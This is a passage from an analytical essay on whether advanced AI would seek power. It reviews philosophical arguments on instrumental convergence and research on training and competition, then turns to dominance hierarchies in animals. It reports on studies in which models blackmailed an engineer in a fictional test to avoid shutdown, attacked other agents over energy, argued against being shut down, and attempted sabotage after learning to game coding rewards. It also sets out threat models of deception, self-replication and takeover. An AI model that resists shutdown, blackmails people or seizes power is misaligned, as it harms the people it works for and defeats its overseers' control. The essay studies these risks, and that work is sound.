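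When two sides compete for land, the loser is merely in the way. Ngo and colleagues argue that some kinds of power involve more direct conflict, since one side's military strength is the other side's weakness. People would also use their power to switch off or correct a misbehaving machine, which gives the machine a reason to take that power away. If it did, it would dominate people without having a drive for dominance.

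### How much the machine would care

None of this shows how strong the motive would be, or whether a machine would act on it at the expense of everything else. A chess robot could have some reason to rob a bank but a much stronger reason to keep playing. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal but thinks the claim may be of little use for prediction, partly because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they bring.

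In a later essay, Carlsmith writes that he had himself left the idea of convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work. An AI with some incentive to seek power will seize it only if its plans govern what it does and it cares about results far enough ahead for the power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes to finish a piece of code, for example, may have no time to hack into extra computers, however helpful they would be. Seizing power must also be the AI's best option, given everything else it cares about.

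He compares the machine to an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, with an even chance of getting away with it. The money would be useful to her, but she may like her job, dislike lying and stealing, and dread prison or a life on the run. So we can't predict whether she will try it just from knowing that the money would be useful.

Her reasons for holding back would be much weaker if the theft were certain to succeed and she could choose among a thousand ways of doing it. She wouldn't have to fear failure, and she could probably find a method that didn't trouble her conscience much. Carlsmith thinks an AI that could take over the world this easily would need only a slight preference for doing so. LeCun's point that instrumental goals are weak motives would then be little reassurance. Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that the first superintelligent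 AI would be able to do this if progress were very fast, but he doesn't think it is certain, because slightly weaker AIs would already exist by then and people could have used them to work on security.

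## The view that convergence is real but too weak to predict domination

Other critics, most of them philosophers, don't rely on the evolutionary argument. They accept that power would help a machine with many of the goals it might have, but they don't think it follows that the machine would take over. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that we can begin to see the outlines of an argument for fearing existential catastrophe (human extinction, or something about as bad and as permanent) as the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine. The critics think nobody has completed that argument.

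### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people tend to run together:

- **Goal Realization.** Some things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
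- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.** They are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

Bostrom defines convergence as the first claim and takes it to imply the second. Several later authors define it as the first claim alone. But predicting domination requires the third claim, which is much stronger.

Thorstad is sure that money would help him with many of his goals. But he wouldn't rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He might sometimes compromise on these values, but he wouldn't abandon them even for a great deal of money. World domination is further from what most people want than robbing a bank, and he thinks most would turn it down even if they expected to succeed.

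Gallow (2024) gives a similar example in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway. He objects that people show only that power would be useful to an AI, then say the AI "will be incentivised" to gain power, and then conclude that it will probably seek power.

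Gallow's example differs from Thorstad's because Gallow is put off by the drawbacks, and might change his mind if he could make a billion dollars in an afternoon. He objects to the assumption that drawbacks shrink as intelligence rises, because a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, and we don't know what an alien intelligence wants. That is a fair objection about dislikes, but delay and the risk of failure count against almost any goal, and greater ability usually reduces both. This reply doesn't affect Thorstad's example, because he already assumes that he would get away with the robbery and only his values hold him back.

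The best reply to Thorstad is that a machine may not have those values. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine cares only about decimals, so it has no scruples to weigh against the money. Thorstad accepts that this is the question in dispute. He says the worried side must show that AIs would care so little about the consequences that they would accept the catastrophic disempowerment of humanity in exchange for power.

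Thorstad may be asking for too much. His third claim concerns a wide range of agents, but Carlsmith's argument, as Thorstad sets it out, requires only that some misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways. Precautions can be justified even if most systems would never do so.

### Whether training would leave out the scruples

The usual argument that machines will lack the right values starts from misalignment, meaning goals that people didn't intend or wouldn't want. Thorstad agrees that some misalignment is likely, but not all of it is dangerous. A machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be bad enough to fear. In "catastrophic underweighting", the machine cares far too little about whether people lose control. In "rapid swamping", it cares so much about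 something else that, by its own values, the amount it could realistically get would outweigh the harm of disempowering everyone.

The evidence that training goes wrong comes largely from simple systems, like the boat-racing AI in Carlsmith's report. Another system, rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad thinks such failures are a poor guide to advanced systems, because those systems don't need to be given their goals as crude formulas and meet a much wider range of situations in training.

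Thorstad tried out one of Russell's examples, in which a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with this sole aim, and it listed sensible research strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours, it refused, explaining that its goal would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm.

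This improves on Pinker's argument that an intelligent machine would understand what we meant, because the model also declined, at least in conversation, to pursue the crude goal at any cost. But Thorstad himself points out that a system that wanted to disempower people would hardly help itself by telling us. A decent machine and a deceitful one would therefore give the same answer, so the test can't distinguish them. His stronger point is that no known case of a machine learning the wrong goal, including the bucket over the head, comes close to the severe misalignment that the argument needs, which is indifference to the fate of humanity.

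### An agent with random desires

Thorstad also doubts that the theorems of Turner and colleagues can fill the gap. Gallow had already built his own mathematical model to find out what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if we knew nothing about its final goals, which he calls desires.

He names the agent Sia. He grants, for the sake of argument, that Sia has desires and that we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires unless someone designs them carefully. He has doubts about both assumptions. For instance, a machine trained for a task might be more likely to want to do that task than to want any of countless other things.

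In the model, a "world" is a complete way that things could turn out, including what Sia herself does. Her desires give every world a number, which is higher the more she likes that world. Gallow draws the numbers at random, under three conditions. We expect the same number for every world, each number is as likely to fall a given distance above that expectation as below it, and learning the number for one world tells us nothing about any other. Sia then picks the act with the highest expected value. For an act A, this is

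Σ D(W) × P_A(W)

where D(W) is the number for world W, P_A(W) is the probability of that world if she does A, and the sum runs over all worlds.

It follows that for any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. If she has to choose between seizing a power station and dancing the Macarena, she is equally likely to choose either. The odds can become uneven when she has three or more options or faces a series of choices, and Gallow finds three such biases.

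The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act leads to one world for certain, its value is a single random number. If it might lead to any of several worlds, its value is an average of several random numbers, which will usually be closer to the middle, and a middling value seldom beats a whole field of rivals. Suppose that the numbers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The standard deviation of an act's value is then

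σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²)

If the utility of each world is drawn independently with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is σ when the result is certain, about 0.71σ when two worlds are equally likely, and 0.5σ when four are. In Gallow's illustration, Sia has a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable of three acts, 33% for the next and 29% for the least predictable. The effect is modest, and the most predictable act is also the most likely to be the worst.

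The second bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose that Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, or change them so that she will certainly choose *a*. Changing them leads to one particular world, while keeping them lets her choose whichever she likes better of two other worlds. If the values she places on the three worlds all come from the same bell curve, each world is equally likely to be her favorite, so she keeps her desires two times out of three.

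The third bias is towards choices that leave more choices open later. Suppose Sia is shown ten prizes, one a day, and each day must either take the prize and end the game or wait for the next one. If she refuses the first nine, she must take the last. The chance that she likes the first prize best is one in ten, so nine times out of ten she will wait on the first day, although we don't know which prize she is waiting for.

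### Why Gallow thinks the biases fall short

Bostrom's list of instrumental goals included keeping one's final goals, which Gallow thinks is the most plausible item. A machine biased toward keeping its final goals might refuse to let people shut it down to change those goals. But people might also be useful for achieving them, so this bias doesn't imply that the machine would want to get rid of people.

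He is more doubtful about the rest of the list. If Sia improved her own thinking, she might leave more to chance, since she can't know what she would choose afterwards. Removing humanity might make the distant future more predictable, but the plan would depend on people's responses, which are hard to predict. A world without people might also offer her fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on us.

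A bias towards keeping choices open is different from a bias towards staying alive. In another of Gallow's games, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so with random desires she will probably play. But the example works only because the safe option leaves her with nothing more to decide. Normally an agent has far more choices ahead of it if it stays alive, so the bias would tend to favour survival. Gallow accepts that the two biases may overlap in particular decisions.

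He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". If you ask him to pick a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people prefer round numbers, but it would still be foolish to bet on 500,000,000. Similarly, Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, yet very unlikely to do either.

### Single plans and kinds of plan

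When Gallow circulated a draft online, one reader objected that he had compared individual plans when he should have compared groups of plans. Suppose an agent has a million steps in which to alter the world. It could make a million small changes, or it could first improve its technology and then make 999,999 larger changes. Gallow's result is that a randomly chosen set of desires is equally likely to favour either of these two plans. But the convergence thesis concerns all the plans that begin with better technology, taken together, against all those that don't. Almost every agent's best plan could begin with better technology even if, for any two particular plans, each is equally likely to be the better one. In the same way, every ticket in a raffle has the same chance, but somebody who holds 900 of the 1,000 tickets will probably win.

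This seems right, and Gallow's game with the prizes illustrates it. "Take the first prize" and "wait, then take the second" have even odds against each other, but Sia still waits nine times out of ten. Gallow replied that the reader's example involves two opposing biases. More plans may begin with the step that gains power, which favours taking it, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against them. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger. The reader answered that even if both biases were removed, by making the results certain and the number of available actions the same, better technology would still help because each later action would achieve more.

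Other readers objected to the assumption that how much Sia wants one world is unrelated to how much she wants another. Someone who loves a world with a billion paper clips will presumably also love a world with a billion and one. Gallow's model treats the two desires as independent, so it leaves out the steady preference for more of something that makes resources so useful to Bostrom's machines. Gallow replied that he had picked the most natural way of representing complete ignorance about an agent's desires, and that anyone who objects should propose a better one. That is a reasonable demand to make of Bostrom's side, but Gallow's even odds still depend on a kind of randomness that few real goals would have.

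### Useful compared with what?

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that an action promotes a goal only by comparison with some particular alternative. On the natural understanding, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, which requires something to compare it with. Doing nothing can't always be that comparison. If a university is going to hire Artie unless he pesters it, doing nothing will get him the job, but it can't make his success more likely than doing nothing would.

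His example is a man called Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. This gives us a reason to avoid Brett only if those are his only options.

Sharadin thinks the claim that machines have a reason to seek extreme resources is misleading in the same way. Extreme resources are better than none for almost any goal, but a machine will rarely have to choose between the two. He suggests, half-jokingly, that we could prevent that choice from arising by giving every agent a basic income. The danger depends on whether extreme resources are better than moderate ones, and for many goals they are not. A dollar will buy a stick of gum as surely as a million dollars will, and a person who wants to be middle-class has a reason to avoid great wealth.

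On another account of promotion, an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the agent wants. An extra dollar doesn't bring a millionaire any closer to a world in which he has bought the gum, so this account supports Bostrom even less. The account also has trouble explaining how ordinary preparation promotes a goal, since charging a robot's battery doesn't make the kitchen any cleaner. Sharadin notes that defenders usually combine it with an account based on probability.

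Bostrom's favourite examples are open-ended goals, such as calculating pi, for which more computers would always help. Sharadin replies that someone would first have to show that superintelligent machines are likely to have such goals. He adds that pursuing resources is different from having them. He would happily own many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them, because the pursuit is difficult and can fail in devastating ways. This is the same as Gallow's point about billionaires, and it becomes weaker as machines become more capable. Sharadin has a strong case against the claim that machines would have a reason to seek extreme resources almost whatever their goals are. His argument is much less reassuring about a very capable machine that we know has an enormous task.

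### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

The argument for goal preservation, Gallow's most plausible item, was that a chess robot that came to care about draughts as well would play less chess. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) object in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent that drops a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has.

Suppose Marian needs two days to paint a wall blue, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She spends the first day painting and doesn't press it, so on the second day the wall is unfinished but she no longer wants it blue. Southan, Ward and Semler would say that she never neglects the means to something she wants at the time.

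A critic in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argued that the woman who wants a blue wall makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall then, and she knows she won't get it unless she presses. The paper's answer is that her plan fails only later, when it is no longer her plan. But people can be irrational about means before anything has failed. Someone who wants to catch an early train tomorrow and deliberately doesn't set an alarm is already being irrational tonight.

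Whether an agent would press the button depends largely on how it judges the future. A planner like LeCun's ranks the results it predicts by its present objective, so it would press the button if that objective covered the second day and nothing outweighed it. An agent that judged each day by the goal it had on that day wouldn't need to press it, but one participant pointed out that such an agent would have a reason to swap its goal for one that is very easy to satisfy.

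Southan stressed in the same discussion that the paper argues only that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Keeping a goal is usually useful, and a rational agent may well do so. An AI might also do so for other reasons. One commenter thought developers were likely to build AIs that keep their goals, partly because humans roughly do and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs that don't. If the developers then got the values even slightly wrong, a powerful AI might decide that it could serve those values better with more power, and eventually take over. Southan called this a strong argument, provided that a superintelligence won't be totally alien.

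The phrase "slightly wrong" is the weak point, because the danger depends partly on which values are wrong. Thorstad's green-tea machine has slightly wrong values but is harmless if it gives enough weight to people's control over their own lives. A machine that gave no weight to that control could be very dangerous even if its other values were perfect.

### What the critics share with each side

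These philosophers agree with Russell and Bostrom that a machine could seek power because it is useful, without any drive for dominance, but they share LeCun and Pinker's view that we shouldn't expect domination by default. Their reasons differ from LeCun's, which depend on engineers adding safeguards. Thorstad expects capable machines to pick up reasonably decent values in training, while Gallow and Sharadin argue that we can't tell what a machine will do until we know its goals.

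Gallow and Sharadin therefore give us a reason to be uncertain about catastrophe, but a gap in the argument for it doesn't make it unlikely. Gallow allows that the biases he found may be grounds for worry, and he wants careful empirical work on which desires, if any, future AI systems are likely to have.

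## The view that training or competition can instil the drive unintentionally

Some researchers accept that a machine will want to dominate only if people give it that drive, but they point out that people could do so unintentionally. Engineers choose the text a language model learns from and the rewards it receives instead of writing its motives directly, and then they release it into a market where some systems spread and others disappear. The text, the rewards or the competition could each give a machine a motive that no engineer chose.

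Most of the evidence concerns self-preservation. A drive for dominance could arise in the same ways, but researchers have tested for it much less.

### Imitating people, and imitating stories about machines

A language model learns to predict human writing, and people write a great deal about winning, getting promoted and staying alive. To continue a speech by an ambitious senator, a model needs some representation of what ambitious senators want. This is harmless by itself, but once developers turn the model into an agent, it acts out its predictions of what a character would do next. That character is usually an AI assistant, and many of the AIs in books and films are like HAL and Skynet. The stories that LeCun and Zador accused of misleading the public may therefore also have taught models to behave like those AIs.

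In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2023) found that training on human feedback could make models express a stronger desire to avoid shutdown. They compared models of different sizes and with different amounts of feedback training, but didn't vary the text the models first learned from.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models trained on different writing about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed about 9% of the documents, which took out most writing about AI, including stories about evil machines. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text plus millions of invented documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in the third model's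 documents and well in the fourth's.

The researchers then gave the models thousands of dilemmas, each with one good answer and one bad one. In one dilemma, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The bad answers usually offered something useful for many goals, such as resources or survival. The invented documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the dilemmas, and the researchers kept the remaining situations out of the documents as a check.

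| Training text | Bad answers, situations covered | Bad answers, questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give the bad answer half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The good examples had by far the largest effect. Filtering also helped, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. But the documents about badly behaved AIs made no difference to the results on the held-out questions. After the further training that developers normally give a model, the model trained on those documents did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

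Choosing between two written answers is also very different from acting. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied what models did when they had the chance to misbehave. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail and many described events as ordinary as a difficult conversation.

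Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The models seem to have learned more from a description of good character than from examples of good behaviour alone.

Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude mistook the test for the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction would. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. But when one model explained why it had chosen blackmail, its reasoning was essentially Bostrom's and not much like HAL's. It wrote that its goal was to serve American interests and that being decommissioned would end its ability to do so. A model can learn instrumental reasoning from human writing as easily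 as a fear of death, so even behaviour that comes from imitation may not reflect a drive.

The philosopher Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that imitation produces only the appearance of a motive. He argues that a chatbot that deceives someone is no more pursuing its own interests than a chatbot that professes undying love is in love. He admits that the appearance can be "worrying enough", and the difference would matter little to an engineer being blackmailed. But it matters for predicting behaviour, because an animal keeps its drives from one situation to the next, whereas an imitated motive might disappear when the prompt suggests a different sort of story.

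A survival simulation gives this view some support. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language-model agents on a grid where every step used energy and agents died when they ran out. Agents could share energy or kill each other for it, and the prompt didn't tell them to survive. In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with little energy and nowhere else to get more. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in half. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials.

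When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. They take this as a sign of a genuine survival instinct, since the model fought less when only a game was at stake. It is at least as likely that the added sentence changed the kind of story the model was continuing. One of the Gemini models attacked just as often when told it was in a game. Every percentage is also a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests very few trials per model.

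In another test, agents had instructions to fetch treasure by crossing a poisoned area that would soon kill them. GPT-4o obeyed in a third of these trials, but in all of them when the path was safe. An agent that expects to die on the way has a reason to turn back even if it cares only about the treasure. The result could therefore reflect either a survival instinct or the reasoning of Russell's coffee robot.

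Training text can also change how a model responds to shutdown without mentioning AI or survival. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to find small sets of ordinary-looking questions and answers that change a model in unexpected ways. They looked for eight side effects, including resisting shutdown by arguing, bargaining or appealing to the user's guilt. They found 6,575 sets of about 150 examples each. Although they searched with a single small model, 72% of the sets had the same effect on all five other models they tried.

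The researchers went looking for these sets, so the total doesn't measure how often developers train on one by accident. Their study of whether experts could predict the side effects gives a better indication. It used 64 sets, eight chosen for each behaviour. About two-thirds made the model resist shutdown more, though only eight had been chosen for that behaviour. The experts named a side effect that the set really had in 63% of trials, little better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

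Ye and colleagues attribute the frequent resistance to the model's greater willingness to engage after further training. The original model had often answered questions about its shutdown with a disclaimer or a stock refusal. The effects were also often small, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. Even so, developers can't rely on reading the training data to predict what attitudes it will produce.

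### Habits that outlast their usefulness

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a system was doing when it earned reward, so a system that gained from seeking power in training may keep seeking it where it is no longer useful. Suppose that engineers train a household robot in thousands of homes where it finishes more chores if it first collects all the keys. It might go on collecting keys in a house with no locks. A robot that chose its actions by predicting their results would collect the keys only if it expected them to help.

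If the robot came to value the keys themselves, having them would be a final goal, but not a dominance drive, because keys are not people. To produce a dominance drive, training would have to reward control over others in many different tasks. This might happen if the robot did better whenever it stopped people from interrupting it or beat a rival to something they both needed.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned to seize ramps, but doing so helped them win. To show that this had become a habit independent of its usefulness, someone would have to test whether the agents still seized ramps in a world where ramps were useless.

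There is better evidence that bad habits can spread from one kind of task to another. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that a model that learned to cheat for reward on coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere, including by attempting sabotage. However, training rewarded the model for cheating, not for gaining power.

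Kutasov and colleagues considered whether something similar explained Claude's blackmail. Its training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect. They came to doubt both explanations, partly because further reinforcement learning made their models behave better, even a model that had not seen the special documents. But they had chosen training tasks meant to make the models harmless, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to an agent trained mostly on tasks where extra access helped it succeed.

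The best objection to this account is that training need not reward power so indiscriminately. If taking the keys sometimes wasted time or earned a penalty, the robot would have to learn when they were worth taking. Developers can design such tasks, provided they notice the habit forming.

### Competition between systems

LeCun and Zador's argument depends on AI never having gone through natural selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, replies that it is about to. Natural selection doesn't need DNA. It needs three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

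- **Variation.** Individuals differ from one another. AI agents can differ in their goals, knowledge and ability to plan.
- **Inheritance.** Later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers modify old models to make new ones, and they reuse designs and training data even when they start afresh.
- **Differential survival.** Some variants spread more than others. Companies run more copies of the agents that work well, and their rivals imitate them.

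Hendrycks imagines a company that tells its agent not to break the law, and a competitor that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable illegal things. If it outperforms the first agent, other companies will copy it or lose business. Hendrycks expects that after many rounds of this, the most successful agents will deceive people, gather power and resist deactivation, even though nobody intended to build such agents. A few careful developers wouldn't prevent this, because less careful ones would outcompete them.

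He calls such agents "selfish", but he means only that their behaviour helps them spread at others' expense. An agent could behave this way because power is useful for its task, out of habit, or because it wants power for its own sake. Selection would favour all three kinds of agent equally if their behaviour were the same.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but argue that these conditions are too weak to predict selfishness. In the wild, variation is blind and most changes are small, whereas AI developers can foresee some of the effects of a change, redesign a system completely and borrow ideas from unrelated systems. Boudry and Friederich therefore think AI development is more like animal breeding. Most dog breeds are friendly despite millennia of selection because breeders have ruthlessly selected against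 aggression, as an article from Human Progress points out. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will be submissive or sycophantic because people select it for being useful to them.

The outcome therefore depends on what people select for and on "who controls reproduction", as Boudry puts it in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). He and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs would be a grave danger if they escaped human supervision and reproduced on their own.

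In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also distinguish between breeding and uncontrolled evolution, but they are less confident that the breeders will stay in control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, animal breeders have selected for traits that don't affect people's ability to control the animals' reproduction. Developers select AI for its cognitive abilities, which could help it escape control, and this difference weakens the comparison with dogs.

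In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the same three scientists add that developers of complex systems can test only outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that dog breeders also succeeded for millennia without understanding genetics. He also argues that a language model in use gains nothing by deceiving people, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works.

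This is convincing for a single conversation but less so for the process that decides which models people use. Developers release the versions that do well in tests and build later models from them. If a model did well partly because it hid its faults, that tendency could spread even if the model had no drive to spread. Hendrycks lists a milder trait, merely appearing useful, among those that competition might favour. But hiding faults is not the same as wanting power, and developers who discovered the deception would have strong reason to select against it.

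Uncontrolled evolution would be a different matter. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, either without being explicitly told to or by breaking into vulnerable computers. They accept that this behaviour didn't evolve. For selection to start, the copies would also have to differ in ways they passed on, and keep reproducing for many generations. In one of Masumori and Ikegami's simulations the agents multiplied exponentially, but they all ran on GPT-4o-mini, so there were no differences between models for selection to act on. Boudry thinks uncontrolled evolution is a serious enough possibility to justify a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

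### Which routes remain open to LeCun's planner

LeCun's objective-driven AI would avoid most of the danger from imitation. The videos used to train a planner would show many people competing for status, and the planner might become good at predicting what they do. But it would use those predictions to choose actions that meet its own objectives, so it could learn how ambitious people behave without becoming ambitious itself.

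A drive for dominance could still enter through the cost functions that define a machine's goals. LeCun wants to hardwire empathy and subservience into machines, but nobody knows how to write empathy as a formula, so engineers would probably have to learn at least part of it from people. Suppose they infer what people value from recordings of office life, which show employees working hard for grander titles and larger teams. A planner might learn from these that Maria is pleased when she gets promoted, and help her. But if it learned that promotion itself is good and applied this to itself, it would have acquired something close to a dominance drive, although no engineer had chosen it.

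A habit of seeking extra access could also return if such access usually came before low costs in training. The critic, the trainable part of LeCun's design that predicts future costs, might then learn to associate access itself with low costs and favour it even where it was useless. Engineers could correct the critic with more varied training, since the hardwired costs it tries to predict would stay the same. The small planner in a 2026 paper co-written by LeCun doesn't have this problem, because it ranks plans only by how close they come to a picture of the goal.

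Competition would affect planners as much as language models. Hendrycks expects selection to operate however engineers build AI, and in LeCun's design it could weaken the safeguard terms. Strict safeguards rule out some plans that would do the task faster or more cheaply. If customers preferred the faster machine and regulators didn't intervene, companies with weaker safeguards would gain business and others would copy them. The planners that prevailed might still have no wish to dominate anyone, but they would have weaker safeguards against seeking power when it helped with their tasks.

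## Is dominance in animals and people a separate drive or a way of getting resources?

LeCun and Zador cite elephants and orangutans to show that an animal can be clever without being domineering. Their examples are partly right, but in field studies these animals fight more when there is more to fight over, which is closer to what Russell and Bostrom would expect.

### What biologists mean by dominance

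Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe was ten when he began to write down which of his family's chickens pecked which. Some hens could peck all the others, and some were pecked by the whole flock. He published these observations in 1922. According to *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022), biologists have since found some kind of pecking order, or dominance hierarchy, in nearly all animal societies.

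The standard definition, by the biologist Drews, describes dominance as "an attribute of the pattern of repeated, agonistic interactions between two individuals". (Agonistic behaviour includes threats and submission as well as fighting.) One of the two consistently wins, and the other normally gives way, which saves both of them a fight. If a hen called Greta has chased another, Henny, off the grain ten times, and Henny now steps aside when Greta walks up, Greta dominates Henny.

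Under this definition, Greta may only want the grain, or she may like seeing Henny move. Schjelderup-Ebbe thought hens enjoyed dominating others, and wrote of the "satisfied pecking-lust" on a top hen's face. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers argued over whether dominance was a trait of the individual at all. Those who studied monkeys and apes had often measured it by which animals got food or matings, but then found that success in getting these didn't correlate closely with winning fights. Most researchers now treat dominance as a relationship between two animals, so a hen can dominate one flock and be at the bottom of another without any change in her character.

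A dominance hierarchy is therefore not evidence of a dominance drive, and animals without a hierarchy may still have the drive.

High rank usually brings more offspring, though not in every species, and keeping it can have drawbacks. Fights between groups can also bring benefits. In *Foraging benefits of winning intergroup encounters in colobus monkeys*, researchers watched females during and just after clashes over particular trees. The females were feeding in 23% of observations in the disputed trees and 17% of those in other trees.

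Benefits like these help to explain why natural selection favoured fighting, but they don't show what the animal itself wants. People like sugar for its own sake, although the taste for it evolved because sugar supplies energy. Similarly, animals could seek dominance as a final goal, even if they evolved to do so because it got them resources.

One way to test whether dominance is a separate drive is to see whether an animal will seek a fight that gains it no resources. Falkner and colleagues did roughly this in *Hypothalamic control of male aggression-seeking behavior* (2016). They trained male mice to poke their noses into a port to gain access to a weaker male, which they could then attack. Some mice worked for the chance to attack, so aggression can be rewarding in itself. This is good evidence for LeCun and Zador's view that evolution can build in a drive for dominance, although wanting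 to attack another mouse is not quite the same as wanting to outrank it.

### Rank orders from simple rules

Rank orders can also form among agents that have no wish for rank. In DomWorld, a computer model, each agent has a number that represents its fighting power. Agents move closer together when they are far apart, and may fight when they get too close. If agents i and j have powers Dᵢ and Dⱼ, the chance that i wins is

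Dᵢ / (Dᵢ + Dⱼ)

After the fight, the winner's power rises and the loser's falls by

S × (1 − the winner's chance of winning)

where S stands for the intensity of aggression. Suppose that two agents both start at 1 and S is 0.5. Each has an even chance. The winner rises to 1.25 and the loser drops to 0.75, so the winner has a 62.5% chance in the next fight and, if it wins again, about 72% in the one after. A lucky first win can grow into a settled rank. Biologists call this the winner-loser effect, and they have found it in insects, spiders, fish, birds and mammals.

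Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk (2022), in *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure*, compared the model with an earlier study of hens in groups of four. The hens' rank orders were strikingly linear, meaning the top hen dominated all the others, the second dominated all but the top one, and so on. Differences in size or strength don't seem to account for this. Chase and Lindquist (2016), in *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies*, found that explanations based on individual differences did poorly for both hens and cichlid fish. They have also suggested that hens know the rank order of their group and try to make it linear.

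DomWorld's agents have no such knowledge. Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk raised the intensity of aggression until the model's rank orders were as linear as the hens', and the model then reproduced many other features of how the hens had established their ranks. Much of the resemblance disappeared when they removed the winner-loser effect or the agents' positions in space. Positions matter because losers flee to the edge of the group, so agents mostly meet others of similar rank, and those at the bottom rarely defeat those at the top.

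However, the agents in this version attack anyone who comes too close. The model explains how fights could turn into a rank order, but not why the agents fight. *Female Dominance over Males in Primates* uses a version of the same model, in which the fights represent competition over things such as food and mates, without specifying which.

Agents can also learn to form rank orders. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes 300 populations of six agents that learned by trial and error in a simulated chicken coop. Nobody programmed a hierarchy or rewarded rank for its own sake. The populations settled into 248 different rank orders, of which only 17 contained a cycle, where A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If a coin toss had decided which agent dominated in each pair, about 2% of the possible results would have had no cycles.

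So machines that never went through natural selection can come to dominate one another in the biologist's sense. This doesn't mean they had a drive for dominance, since an agent may have learned to give way to another simply because resisting usually did it more harm than good.

### Elephants

LeCun and Zador write in Scientific American that female Asian elephants live in "tightly cooperative groups" without clear hierarchies or matriarchs. The part about hierarchies and matriarchs fairly describes what de Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer (2016) found in a national park in Sri Lanka, reported in *Fission–fusion processes weaken dominance networks of female Asian elephants*. In six years of fieldwork, they recorded only 75 interactions in which one female dominated another. Researchers in Kenya had recorded 264 among female African savannah elephants in far fewer hours.

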